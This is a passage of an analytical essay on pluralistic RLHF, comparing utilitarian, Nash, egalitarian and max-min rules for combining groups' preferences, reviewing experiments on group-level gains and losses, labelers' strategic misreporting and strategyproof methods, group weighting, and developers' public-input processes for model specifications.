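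Many chatbot answers look private but are partly shared. In the 80/20 example, suppose that A and C argue opposite sides of a public question, and that each group cares only about how much of the population hears its side. A policy that answers A to group 1 and C to group 2 gives A to 80% of people and C to 20%, so it is worth 0.8 to group 1 and 0.2 to group 2. The Nash rule produced the same values for a collective policy. The groups still conflict when they get separate answers, and the conflict is settled according to their sizes, though nobody chose that rule.

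If people care equally about their own answers and about what the population hears, the same policy is worth 0.9 to group 1 and 0.6 to group 2. Separate answers are still better for both groups than giving everyone B, which is worth 0.5 to each, but some disagreement between the groups remains.

Other answers affect people outside the conversation. A landlord might ask a chatbot to help choose between applicants for a flat. Sorting landlords into groups and serving each group well does not help the applicants. Their interests count only if the developers also give the applicants a reward function and let it influence the answers landlords receive.

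### Who holds the control

Rame and colleagues warn that personalized models could reinforce people's biases and further polarize public debate. They favour "personalization within bounds" and suggest that the separately trained models could set the bounds. Users could choose any mixture of models whose rewards somebody had inspected, but nothing else.

Anyone who can run the separate models can easily cross those bounds, because the formula for multiplying probabilities also accepts weights below 0 and above 1. When Shi and colleagues gave the harmlessness model a negative weight, the answers became much more harmful, although nobody had trained a model to be harmful. An operator who wants to enforce limits would therefore have to control access to the models as well as the settings that users see. Tsoi and Dönmez note that even the ordinary range of weights can make a model less safe, because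 the setting that balances helpfulness against harmlessness can favour helpfulness almost exclusively. They would let the people affected choose which trade-offs to offer.

In GLHF, users don't set weights. The operator lists the groups before training, and the policy depends on what the system can observe about each user, which could include account settings or memory of earlier conversations. If the system misidentified 10% of users in the two-type example, average welfare would be 0.9, compared with 1/2 under any fixed policy. But the misidentified users would get 0 every time, whereas a coin toss would give them 1/2 on average. Operators could reduce this risk by showing users their assigned groups and letting them change the assignment.

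## What groups gain and lose in experiments

Most tests of these methods use attribute rewards or report only an average. A few report results separately for each group or person, so readers can check whether some gained while others lost.

### Max-min training compared with pooling

Chakraborty and colleagues compared their max-min loop with ordinary training on a pooled reward, using Tulu2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. In each of three datasets, GPT-4 simulated two groups of users with opposite instructions. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B, judging first by one group's instruction and then by the other's. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won. Each ratio is the size of the left-hand group relative to the right-hand one.

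| Training | Simple / expert answers | Concise / informative | Friendly / unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.50 / 60.00 | 54.50 / 56.00 | 57.78 / 55.56 |
| Pooled, 1:1 | 56.00 / 51.97 | 53.73 / 54.00 | 55.85 / 52.62 |
| Pooled, 2:1 | 57.78 / 44.00 | 55.55 / 51.72 | 55.56 / 48.89 |
| Pooled, 6:1 | 54.81 / 48.00 | 52.14 / 49.40 | 58.06 / 46.67 |
| Pooled, 10:1 | 55.11 / 45.08 | 53.96 / 45.98 | 56.00 / 45.00 |

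Max-min training raised the win rate by 16 points for the group that wanted expert answers and lowered it by 0.28 points for the group that wanted simple ones, compared with pooling at 2:1. Compared with pooling at 10:1, it raised the win rate for both groups, by 14.92 and 2.39 points respectively. Across the table, the right-hand group gained 2 to 16 points under max-min, and the left-hand group never lost more than 1.05 points.

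These figures, which suggest that a minority can be protected with almost no loss to other groups, overstate what separate rewards achieved. Chakraborty and colleagues describe learning the separate rewards from equal numbers of users in each group, while most of the pooled rewards came from unequal numbers. Balancing the pooled data alone raised the expert group from 44.00 to 51.97, about half of the 16-point gain. Compared with this balanced 1:1 row, which is the fairest comparison, max-min gained 8.03 points for the expert group and between 0.77 and 2.94 points for the groups in the other two datasets.

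Differences of that size could easily be due to chance. The test used 50 prompts, and if each prompt gave one verdict, every win rate in the table has a standard error of about 7 points. The differences all go in the same direction, but the comparisons reuse the same three max-min models and the same prompts, so they aren't independent evidence. GPT-4 supplied both the training preferences and the final verdicts, and real users might have judged the answers differently.

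Both groups gained, which is also surprising because the instructions for simple and expert answers directly conflicted. In the earlier film-review test, a short positive review could please everybody. If the groups had disagreed about every pair of answers, their win rates would have totaled 100%, because each win for one would have been a loss for the other. Under max-min, they totaled 117.5%.

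One possible explanation is that training improved the answers in ways both groups valued, such as accuracy or organization. Another is that the model received each group's instruction when it wrote its answers. The paper phrases the instructions as prompts to "generate/choose" a response but doesn't make clear whether the tested model received them. If it did, its answers were conditioned on the group, and the results don't show how much each group would gain from a single answer given to both.

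### Choosing a statement for people who disagree

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) describes an earlier experiment that collected ratings from real people. A language model with 70 billion parameters read a question and the participants' written opinions, then drafted 16 consensus statements. The system predicted each participant's satisfaction with each draft and chose the draft with the highest average. The welfare function was used only in this last step, so developers could have replaced the average with another rule without retraining the language model.

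Participants agreed more with the chosen statements than with a single draft from the same model or with statements from a model given only three examples in its prompt. They preferred the chosen statements on both more and less divisive questions.

An overall preference for the chosen statements doesn't show how the least satisfied participant fared. Suppose four people rate one draft 7, 7, 7 and 1, and another 5, 5, 5 and 5. The first draft has the higher average, 5.5 against 5, and three of the four people prefer it. An egalitarian rule would choose the second, which raises the dissenter's rating by 4 and lowers everyone else's by 2. Later research on consensus statements has used rules that protect dissenters more. Blair and Larson searched for statements that suit the least satisfied participant, and Chooi and colleagues adapted vetoes for coalitions.

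### One vector for everyone's welfare

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, calculate gains and losses for individual people. They study choices between two options, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. A person's utility for an option is a weighted sum of the option's features, and the weights differ from person to person.

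Suppose a food charity uses a model to choose between two recipients. The first is poorer by 2 units but farther away by 1. Person 1 gives poverty a weight of 1 and distance a weight of −1, and so prefers the first recipient by 1. Person 2 uses weights of 0.2 and −1, and so prefers the second recipient by 0.6. If the model picks the first recipient 80% of the time, which is 30 percentage points more often than a coin toss would, person 1 gains 0.3 · 1 = 0.3 relative to the coin toss and person 2 loses 0.3 · 0.6 = 0.18.

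There is another way to get the same numbers. Multiplying the difference in features, (2, 1), by 0.3 gives (0.6, 0.3). Applying person 1's weights to this vector gives 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, and applying person 2's gives 0.12 − 0.3 = −0.18. Averaging such vectors over all the model's decisions gives what Wojtowicz and colleagues call its impact:

ψ = average over decisions of (p − ½) · (features of first option − features of second)

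Here p is the probability that the model picks the first option. Person n's welfare is θₙ · ψ, where θₙ is the list of that person's weights and ψ is a vector with one number per feature. This vector is enough to calculate the model's effect on everybody, however many decisions the model makes.

The possible impact vectors form a convex set, as the value vectors of randomized policies do. Each person's welfare is linear in ψ, and so is the average, so finding the best impact is a linear program, which computers can solve exactly even with a separate guarantee for every person. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that for each impact inside the set, some setting of the model's weights produces it. To produce an impact on the edge, the model would have to make some choices with certainty, which it can approach but not reach.

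### Setting limits on harm

Harm-bounded alignment, one use of this framework, maximizes average welfare while keeping each person's welfare at or above a floor. It gives everyone the kind of floor that Latham and Moharrami set for one protected group. The solution again maximizes a weighted sum, with extra weight for people who would otherwise fall below their floors.

Developers can set everyone's floor at zero, which ensures that nobody does worse than with a coin toss. A slightly negative floor might let each person lose up to 5% of the most they could have gained. Developers can also set everyone's floor to the highest minimum that any model can achieve, which gives the egalitarian rule, with ties broken in favour of the higher average.

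Raising the floors never increases the best achievable average, and each further rise of the same size lowers it by at least as much as the one before. The last step up to the egalitarian level may therefore lower the average much more than earlier steps of the same size. Developers might keep most of the protection with a much smaller drop in the average by stopping a little short of that level.

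### Results for four kinds of decisions

Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated individual weights from four sets of human choices.

- Kidney allocation: respondents chose between patients described by features such as years waiting and life years gained.
- Food distribution: 19 stakeholders in a food-rescue program chose which of two recipients should get a donation.
- Chatbot responses: 2,387 people compared answers, which the researchers described by 15 features.
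- Trolley problems: people chose between two groups of characters in life-or-death dilemmas.

Random dictatorship is the only rule with numerical losses reported for all four datasets. For each decision, it picks a person at random and chooses as that person would. Pooled training has the same effect when people always choose the option they value more, everyone judges the same mix of questions, and the model gives each answer as often as the pooled reward predicts. With a weak KL penalty, the model would favour the majority's choices much more strongly.

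The table shows how much lower average welfare is under random dictatorship than under the utilitarian optimum. The average majority is the share of people on the more popular side of a decision. The last column shows how often a person's estimated weights correctly predicted choices left out of the estimate.

| Decisions | Loss of average welfare | Average majority | Choices predicted correctly |
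|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 83% | 87.8% |
| Chatbot responses | 26.0% | 80% | 74.5% |
| Food distribution | 31.0% | 76% | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 71% | 60.1% |

The loss is smaller where people agree more about the decisions. Agreeing on which features matter isn't enough. In the food data, people mostly agreed on whether a feature counted for or against a recipient but weighted the features differently, so they could still disagree when one recipient was poorer and the other lived closer.

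When people chose very consistently, random dictatorship also produced the smallest welfare differences between them in all four datasets. It sometimes follows the minority's preferences, while the utilitarian rule always chooses the option with the higher average utility.

The harm-bounded results cover only the chatbot data. Some people had negative welfare under the utilitarian rule, pooled training and random dictatorship, meaning that a coin toss would have served them better. Harm-bounded alignment kept everyone above the chosen floor, but average welfare fell as the floor rose. Wojtowicz and colleagues chart these results without stating the averages, so the exact size of that fall isn't known. They also don't report a test of the max-min rule, so the experiment doesn't show how it compares in the four domains.

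Most of the welfare loss came from a few people whose floors restricted the model. Removing one of them from the data moved the model back towards the utilitarian optimum and benefited everyone else. The pattern was similar when the floor allowed each person to lose up to 5% of their best possible welfare.

These results are calculated from estimated preferences, and the researchers didn't train a chatbot under any of the rules. They added squared features to test whether simple weighted sums were too restrictive. The added features clearly improved predictions only for kidney allocation. If people's true utilities included the squared terms, choosing the utilitarian model without them would lose between 0.9% and 4.0% of average welfare.

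Welfare also has a narrow meaning here. In the kidney data, it measures how well the model's decisions match a respondent's views about who should receive a kidney. Negative welfare means that the respondent disagrees with the decisions. The measure includes patients' interests only through respondents' opinions, even though a patient who doesn't get the kidney may die.

### When groups want the same thing

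Helping the worst-off group doesn't have to hurt anyone if the groups aren't competing. In *TriAlign*, Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots that adapt their style to a user's social group but should give every group the same facts. On StereoSet, a benchmark about social stereotypes, the original model was 19.4% more accurate than its average for lower-class personas and 20.1% less accurate than its average for upper-class ones.

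In TriAlign, eight copies of a model answer the same question for personas from different groups and revise their answers over several rounds. Another language model compares and scores the answers. The reward depends on factual correctness and the persona's preferred style, with a penalty when one group's correctness differs from the average. The training objective includes a term based on the Nash rule.

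| Training, tested on StereoSet | Average accuracy | Worst group's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.7% | 21.7% |
| TriAlign without the Nash term | 70.8% | 61.3% |
| Full TriAlign | 78.8% | 77.3% |

Adding the Nash term raised average accuracy by 8 points and the worst group's by 16. On MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge benchmark, it raised the average from 78.6% to 80.5% and the worst group's accuracy from 71.3% to 80.0%.

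A correct answer for one group doesn't make another group's answer wrong, so these gains involve no sacrifice. They suggest that focusing on weak results can produce improvements that training on the average misses, but they don't show how the method would balance groups that want opposite answers. The results also may not carry over to real users, because language models wrote the personas and the training data included questions from StereoSet's training set.

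### When protecting the worst-off is expensive

Protecting the worst-off lowers average welfare the most when preferences are directly opposed. Suppose 99 people have the same weights and one person has the opposite. On a scale where each person's best possible welfare is 1 and a coin toss is worth 0, the utilitarian rule gives 1 to each of the 99 and −1 to the other, for an average of 0.98. If nobody's welfare may fall below a floor of 0, everybody gets 0. Even a floor of −0.05 lets the 99 have only 0.05 each. In the 80/20 example, the egalitarian rule likewise lost all of the utilitarian rule's advantage over a coin toss.

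Three people's interests can conflict even if no two of them are direct opposites. If their weight vectors add up to zero, their welfare adds up to zero whatever the model does, so a floor of zero on each person's welfare holds all three at exactly zero. Such combinations are hard to avoid when many people have varied opinions.

Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest a softer guarantee, in which people accept a personal loss if the average gain is large enough. A number γ between 0 and 1 sets the largest loss a person accepts, which equals the average gain at γ = 0.5 and four times the average gain at γ = 0.8. The result can be very sensitive to γ. In the 99-to-1 example, the dissenter loses 1 for every 0.98 gained on average, so γ = 0.5 still blocks every improvement over a coin toss, while γ = 0.51 allows the utilitarian outcome.

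If nothing can satisfy a group, the max-min loop can keep optimizing for that group. Choosing the model with the highest average among those with the highest minimum solves this if the group's value can't change at all. It doesn't help if the value can rise very slightly, because the egalitarian rule would still accept any loss to the other groups for that gain. Setting a floor a little below the highest possible minimum can prevent this.

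When estimates are noisy, protecting the group that seems worst off can harm the others even when no group needs protection. Suppose ten groups all value a policy at 0.5, but each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest of the ten estimates will be about 0.35 on average. A max-min rule would then favour the group with that estimate, although it is no worse off than the others.

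This may have affected the chatbot results, because the researchers estimated 15 weights for each person from only about 57 comparisons. The floors restrict the model most for people with unusual estimated weights, and some of those estimates are probably unusual by chance.

Wojtowicz and colleagues split each person's comparisons in half and used each half to estimate how much every person's participation helped or harmed every other person. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.90 for kidney allocation, 0.46 for food distribution, 0.39 for chatbot responses and 0.08 for trolley problems. The researchers could therefore identify fairly reliably whose participation harmed whom from the kidney data, but hardly at all from the trolley data. For trolley problems, the estimated weights also predicted individual choices with an average loss of 1.005, worse than the 0.693 from always predicting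 50%.

Developers can reduce the risk of fitting a policy to noise by choosing the policy with one part of each group's data and measuring the group's welfare with another. If a group looks badly off in the first part but not in the second, the policy may be responding to noise. Collecting more comparisons from that group would then be more useful than raising the welfare floor.

### Reporting the costs

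An average across groups can hide large losses for some of them. In the test with simple and expert answers, pooling at 2:1 did better than the original model for one group (a 57.78% win rate) and worse for the other (44.00%), but the average of 50.89% suggests a slight improvement. Similarly, some policies in Brodkey and colleagues' coffee test raised average welfare while lowering it for several groups.

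Reporting only the gap between groups can also mislead. Nguyen and colleagues compared TriAlign with another training method, SWIFT, on MMLU-Pro with the preferred style stated in the prompt. The gap between the average and the worst group was 7.4 points for TriAlign and 2.1 for SWIFT, so TriAlign would look less fair by that measure alone. But its worst group had higher accuracy than SWIFT's (75.7% compared with 74.3%), and its average was also higher.

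The worst group's score doesn't show what the other groups lost. Ramesh and colleagues' worst-country results show that the lowest score improved, but readers would need every country's score to see which countries lost accuracy. The worst-served group may also differ between two policies, so a higher minimum doesn't mean that every group improved.

The most useful report would give each group's value under the new policy and under a comparison policy trained on the same data. It would also include the groups' sizes and the uncertainty in each figure. The choice of comparison matters because max-min training left the simple-answer group 0.28 points worse off than 2:1 pooling did, but 1.50 points better off than 1:1 pooling did.

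Win rates, like the comparisons used in training, don't show how strong each preference was. If developers have reward estimates on a common scale, they can also report the average gain or loss. They can report the share of each group's members who ended up worse off too, because a group's average can hide losses among its members, just as a population's average can hide losses among groups.

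## Misreporting, and who sets the groups and weights

When a group's comparisons determine its reward function, its members can change how the policy treats the group by answering differently. A procedure is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. Most of the methods described so far are not strategyproof.

### How misreporting pays

Groups can misreport their preferences to create the differences in scale that distort the utilitarian and egalitarian rules. In the A-B-C example with equal weights and no KL penalty, suppose group 1's members pick A over C 88% of the time instead of an honest 73%. Their fitted reward difference between A and C doubles from 1 to 2, and the utilitarian rule always chooses A. Group 2 can respond by picking C 95% of the time, which raises its difference to 3 and switches the policy to C.

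Under the egalitarian rule, a group can gain by understating how strongly it prefers an option. If group 1's members pick A only 62% of the time, their fitted reward for A halves and they appear worse off. The rule then gives A two thirds of the time instead of half.

Scaling up a group's rewards doesn't change what the Nash rule chooses, but lying about the value of a compromise can. Suppose answer A is worth 1 to group 1 and 0 to group 2, while B is worth 0.9 to each, so the rule always chooses B. If group 1 claims that B is worth only 0.2 to it, the rule chooses A 37.5% of the time and B the rest. Group 1's true value rises from 0.9 to about 0.94, while group 2's falls from 0.9 to about 0.56.

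Pooling doesn't prevent exaggeration. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in ordinary RLHF, when people choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, anyone can gain by answering as if their preferences were stronger than they are. But the effect on a pooled reward is limited. If group 1 supplies half the comparisons and picks A over C 99.9% of the time, A wins 63% of the pooled comparisons, and its pooled reward is 0.55 higher than C's. With separate rewards, group 1's fitted reward for A is 6.9 higher than for C, and averaging that difference with group 2's honest −1 puts A almost 3 points ahead. Separate rewards therefore give exaggeration more influence unless developers limit how large a reward can be.

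### One dishonest labeler

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labelers who each have their own reward function, a weighted sum of known features, so each labeler is in effect a group of one. A dishonest labeler answers every comparison as if they had different weights. The paper proves that neither max-min training nor a utilitarian version of Zhong and colleagues' pessimistic training is strategyproof.

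As an example of max-min training, suppose two responses differ in accuracy and humour. The first scores 0.5 for both, and the second scores 0.75 for accuracy and 0 for humour. Labeler 1 cares only about accuracy, while labeler 2 gives each feature a weight of 0.5.

| | First response | Second response |
|---|---|---|
| True value to labeler 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Value labeler 1 reports | 0 | 0.75 |
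| Value to labeler 2 | 0.5 | 0.375 |

If the labelers answer honestly, max-min training chooses the first response, whose lowest value to any labeler is 0.5. But labeler 1 can pretend to dislike humour as much as they like accuracy. The first response then seems worth nothing to them, so training chooses the second. Labeler 1 gains 0.25 and labeler 2 loses 0.125. If the policy can mix the two responses, it gives the second 57% of the time, and labeler 1 still gains.

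One labeler can do much more damage under the utilitarian version. The proof uses a feature that nobody cares about, such as bullet points. Suppose there are eleven labelers and no weight can exceed 1. Ten of them give accuracy a weight of 0.1, and the eleventh cares only about mentions of a particular brand, with a weight of 1. One answer scores almost 1 for accuracy and 0 for everything else. The other is inaccurate and scores only 0.01 for mentioning the brand, but it scores very slightly higher for bullet points than the first does for accuracy.

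If everyone is honest, the accurate answer has a total value of almost 1 and the other has 0.01, so training chooses the accurate one. The eleventh labeler, who gets nothing from the accurate answer, claims to care only about bullet points, with a weight of 1. Insisting on the brand wouldn't help, because the second answer barely mentions it. The second answer now appears to be worth slightly more than the first, and training chooses it. The other ten labelers lose everything, and the eleventh gains 0.01. Making the brand mention smaller brings the actual total value as close to zero as one likes, which is why Kleine Buening and colleagues call the result almost arbitrarily bad.

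The lie works only because the other ten labelers' preferences are weak. If each of them had given accuracy a weight of 1, the eleventh could not have outweighed them. The proof adds up utilities, although the paper defines welfare as their average. Averaging makes the loss in this example eleven times smaller, but the loss is still 99% of the welfare the policy could have achieved.

### The price of strategyproofness

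Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable welfare for k labelers, even with unlimited data. The proof treats training as an election and applies the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategyproof rule without randomness either always follows one fixed voter or only ever picks between the same two candidates. A related theorem shows that a strategyproof rule with randomness can only be a random mix of these two types.

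Suppose 100 labelers each have a different favourite response, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else. They all have the same second choice, worth just under 1 to each of them. Choosing it gives a total value of nearly 100, while choosing any one labeler's favourite gives about 1.

### Taking the median

Kleine Buening and colleagues get around this limit by making assumptions about the available policies. Their method, the pessimistic median, has four steps.

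1. Fit a set of feature weights to each labeler's comparisons.
2. Put a confidence set around each labeler's weights.
3. For each feature, take the median weight across labelers, and repeat this for every combination of weights in the confidence sets.
4. Choose the policy with the highest value under the least favourable medians.

Exaggeration has little effect on a median. Suppose five labelers give humour weights of −0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. The mean and the median are both 0.3. If the last labeler claims a weight of 10, the mean rises to 2.12 but the median stays at 0.3. That labeler could move the median only by claiming a weight below 0.3, which would move it further from their true weight of 0.9. In the bullet-point example, ten of the eleven labelers give bullet points a weight of 0, so the median is 0 whatever weight the eleventh claims.

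The method assumes that a policy can raise or lower each feature independently of the others. The best policy then increases every feature with a positive median weight and decreases every feature with a negative one, so labelers can't gain on one feature by lying about another. But real features are often linked. Suppose more detail always means greater length, and three labelers have these weights.

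| | Detail | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Labeler 2 | −0.2 | −1 |
| Labeler 3 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Median | −0.2 | 0 |

A long, detailed answer has a total median weight of −0.2, so the policy avoids it. If labeler 1 claims a weight of 0.5 on length, the median for length rises to 0.5 and the total to 0.3. Labeler 1 then gets the detailed answers they wanted, and labeler 2 is worse off.

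When the assumption holds, the method is exactly strategyproof if the true weights are known and approximately strategyproof if they are estimated. With estimated weights, the most a labeler can gain by lying is proportional to √(d/n), ignoring a logarithmic term, where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per labeler. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the possible gain. The bound also depends on how well each labeler's comparisons cover all the policies that a lie could produce, whereas guarantees that assume honest labelers usually require good coverage of only the best policy.

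The welfare guarantee has two terms. One falls as the number of labelers grows, and the other is the estimation error multiplied by the number of labelers. With four times as many labelers, each would have to supply sixteen times as many comparisons to keep the second term from growing.

The first term is too optimistic. Its proof assumes that the median weight approaches the mean as labelers are added, which is true for symmetric distributions but not for skewed ones. In the earlier example, 90% of people preferred the offensive response by 0.5 and the other 10% preferred the alternative by 10.5. The mean preference is 0.6 against the offensive response, but the median is 0.5 in favour of it, however many people take part. Using the median stops one person from swaying the result by faking an extreme preference, but it also ignores how strongly people with real extreme preferences feel.

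### Votes and random choices

Wojtowicz and colleagues record only which option each person prefers, so no one can exaggerate how strongly they prefer it. For choices between two options, they prove that two kinds of rule are strategyproof, meaning that no one can gain by misreporting their preference. Both kinds also follow any preference that everyone shares.

The first is voting on each decision separately. Majority rule works, as does any other rule under which an extra vote for an option never makes it less likely to be chosen and a unanimous vote always wins. A person's vote affects only that decision, and voting for the option they like less can't help them.

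The second is random dictatorship, which follows the preferences of one randomly chosen person on each decision. Developers have to fix each person's chance of being chosen before anyone reports their preferences. Someone who lied would get a worse result when chosen and wouldn't affect the result when someone else was chosen. One trained model can approximate this method by choosing each option with a suitable probability, so developers don't have to keep a separate model for each person.

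The example with the offensive response shows what these rules sacrifice.

| Rule | How often it picks the offensive response | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0% | 0.50 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 0.20 |
| Random dictatorship | 90% | −0.04 |
| Majority vote | 100% | −0.10 |

Both strategyproof rules do worse than a coin toss here because neither accounts for how strongly people feel. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship can lose almost all achievable welfare in the worst case, far more than it lost in their four datasets.

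Majority voting also prevents people from trading one decision for another. A minority that cares a lot about drug doses and little about tone can't concede on tone in return for its preferred choice on doses. Random dictatorship gives the minority some of the decisions, but not necessarily the ones it cares about most. It also gives some users a lone dissenter's choice, even when 99% of people oppose it.

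These proofs take people's reported preferences as given and don't address how to estimate them. If developers infer preferences from noisy comparisons, people may again gain by choosing more consistently than they would if they answered honestly.

### Contractors and organized stakeholders

The theorems show that people could gain by lying, but not how often they lie. That probably depends on who provides the comparisons. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that most preference labels come from paid annotators in managed production systems. A contractor who will never use the model has little reason to manipulate it and may not know how developers will combine the answers.

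Careless answers are a more likely problem. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that annotators often answer without holding a real opinion. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from RLHF data, the majority's judgment of what was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. A contractor with strong political views could still noticeably affect a small group's reward function. One of 40 contractors has limited influence over a pooled reward, but if two supply all the comparisons for a group, each controls half of its reward function.

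Organized stakeholders have more opportunity and more reason to misreport. A trade association or patients' organization would know what it wanted from the model and could tell its members how to answer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that annotators answer strategically once they understand the aggregation rule. Publishing the rule for combining separate rewards lets people object to how developers balance the groups, but it also shows them how to manipulate that balance.

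I would therefore worry more about misreporting when groups negotiate over a model that allocates something valuable than when contractors label general chatbot answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues mention research on payments that make honesty worthwhile, but they think such payments are often impractical. Even a strategyproof rule protects only against lies about preferences, and a stakeholder organization may gain more by changing the list of groups than by lying.

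### Splitting a group

Suppose three groups have equal weights. Group 1 gives A a reward of 1 and C a reward of 0. Groups 2 and 3 each give C a reward of 0.6 and A a reward of 0. Group 1 then splits into two groups with identical preferences, and developers again give every group the same weight. The share of the total weight held by people with group 1's preferences rises from a third to a half.

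| Rule | Three groups | Four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Always C | Always A |
| Nash | A 33% of the time | A 50% of the time |
| Egalitarian | A 37.5% of the time | A 37.5% of the time |

Before the split, C has a higher average reward than A (0.4 to 0.33). After it, A has a higher average than C (0.5 to 0.3), although nobody's preferences have changed. The egalitarian outcome stays the same because duplicating group 1's value doesn't change the minimum.

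The egalitarian rule is vulnerable to a different kind of split. Suppose half of group 1's members give A a reward of 1.4 and the other half give it 0.6, for an average of 1. If the half that gives 0.6 becomes a separate group, it has the lowest value under the old policy, so the rule raises A's share from 37.5% to 50%. This also benefits the half that gives A 1.4.

If each group is weighted by its number of members, splitting a group into identical parts changes neither the utilitarian nor the Nash outcome. But this works only if each person counts once. A retired nurse who belongs to separate groups for nurses, older people and grandparents will count three times unless developers divide her weight among them.

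Somebody also has to decide who belongs to each group. If people can choose their own groups, opponents can join one and weaken its reward function. In an earlier example, 30% of a group's comparisons came from members who preferred C to A, which reduced the fitted difference between the two from 1 to 0.37. Opponents could produce the same effect deliberately. If the operator assigns people to groups, opponents can't do this as easily, but members also can't leave a group that represents them badly. Anyone without a group, like the applicants in the landlord example, has no reward function.

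### How much each group counts

Developers could weight groups equally, by population, or by how strongly the model's decisions affect their members. Suppose group 1 is 80% of the population and group 2 is 20%, but each member of group 2 has five times as much at stake. The three weightings then lead to different policies in the A-B-C example without a KL penalty.

| Weighting | Weights | Utilitarian rule | Nash rule |
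|---|---|---|---|
| By population | 0.80, 0.20 | Always A | A 80% of the time |
| Equal for each group | 0.50, 0.50 | No preference | A 50% of the time |
| By population and stakes | 0.44, 0.56 | Always C | A 44% of the time |

The best argument for weighting groups by population is that it counts each person equally. Nobody gains influence by being in a small group, and organizers can't increase a large group's total weight by splitting it.

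Zhong and colleagues give groups equal weights, which can protect a small group from losing every decision to a larger one. This makes most sense when each group has a distinct interest, as with the farmers and shore residents around a reservoir. A defender would say the farmers' interest in irrigation doesn't become less legitimate because more houses are built on the shore. But each member of group 2 then counts four times as much as each member of group 1, and whoever chooses the groups has a lot of control over the result.

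The case for weighting by stakes is that people with more to lose should have more influence. A patient who might receive the wrong drug dose has a stronger claim than a reader who finds the wording slightly annoying. But stakes are hard to measure. People can gain influence by exaggerating how much they care, whether developers ask them directly or infer it from how consistently they choose. Developers could use outside evidence, such as records of injuries, but somebody would still have to decide how much weight an injury gets relative to a reader's annoyance.

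Adding weights for stakes can also count them twice under the utilitarian rule, which already takes stakes into account if the groups' rewards measure each person's gains and losses on a common scale. The Nash rule ignores the scale of each group's reward, so it doesn't take stakes into account without extra weights.

Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that ordinary RLHF already sets people's weights through the choice of who labels the data. They warn that explicit weights and welfare floors concentrate power in whoever sets them, but they don't say who that should be.

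### What developers say they do

Two large developers have published documents about how they decide what their models should do. Both describe combining people's views in a written text before anyone fits a reward function.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four responses to each of a set of prompts, mostly on subjects where people disagree about the ideal answer. It compared their rankings with those of a language model instructed to apply the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time on average. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

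OpenAI turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes to the text. It adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. It focused on preferences that participants shared and left disagreement among participants to future research. It acknowledged that in some cases no single default will satisfy everyone, and suggested that later work could define several defaults reflecting different perspectives.

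OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose changes, that some changes come from public feedback, and that staff from across the company approve the final version. Users and developers can override many of the defaults, including tone and format, but not the hard safety rules. Neither document describes a deployed model trained with a separate reward function for each group of people. OpenAI states that the Model Spec is not a complete account of its training, so the omission doesn't rule one out.

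Anthropic also uses a written text, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models and, by its own account, plays a crucial role in training. External reviewers gave feedback on it. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a law review article, criticizes the constitution and notes that it ranks Anthropic's instructions above operators' and operators' above users'. This ranking settles conflicts by people's roles, not by how much each group values the result.

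Anthropic had earlier tried a more direct form of public input. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), about 1,000 Americans helped draft a constitution by sharing their preferences on Polis, an online platform for public deliberation, and researchers trained a new model on it. The participants agreed with parts of Anthropic's own constitution and differed on others, but the process still produced one constitution for everyone.
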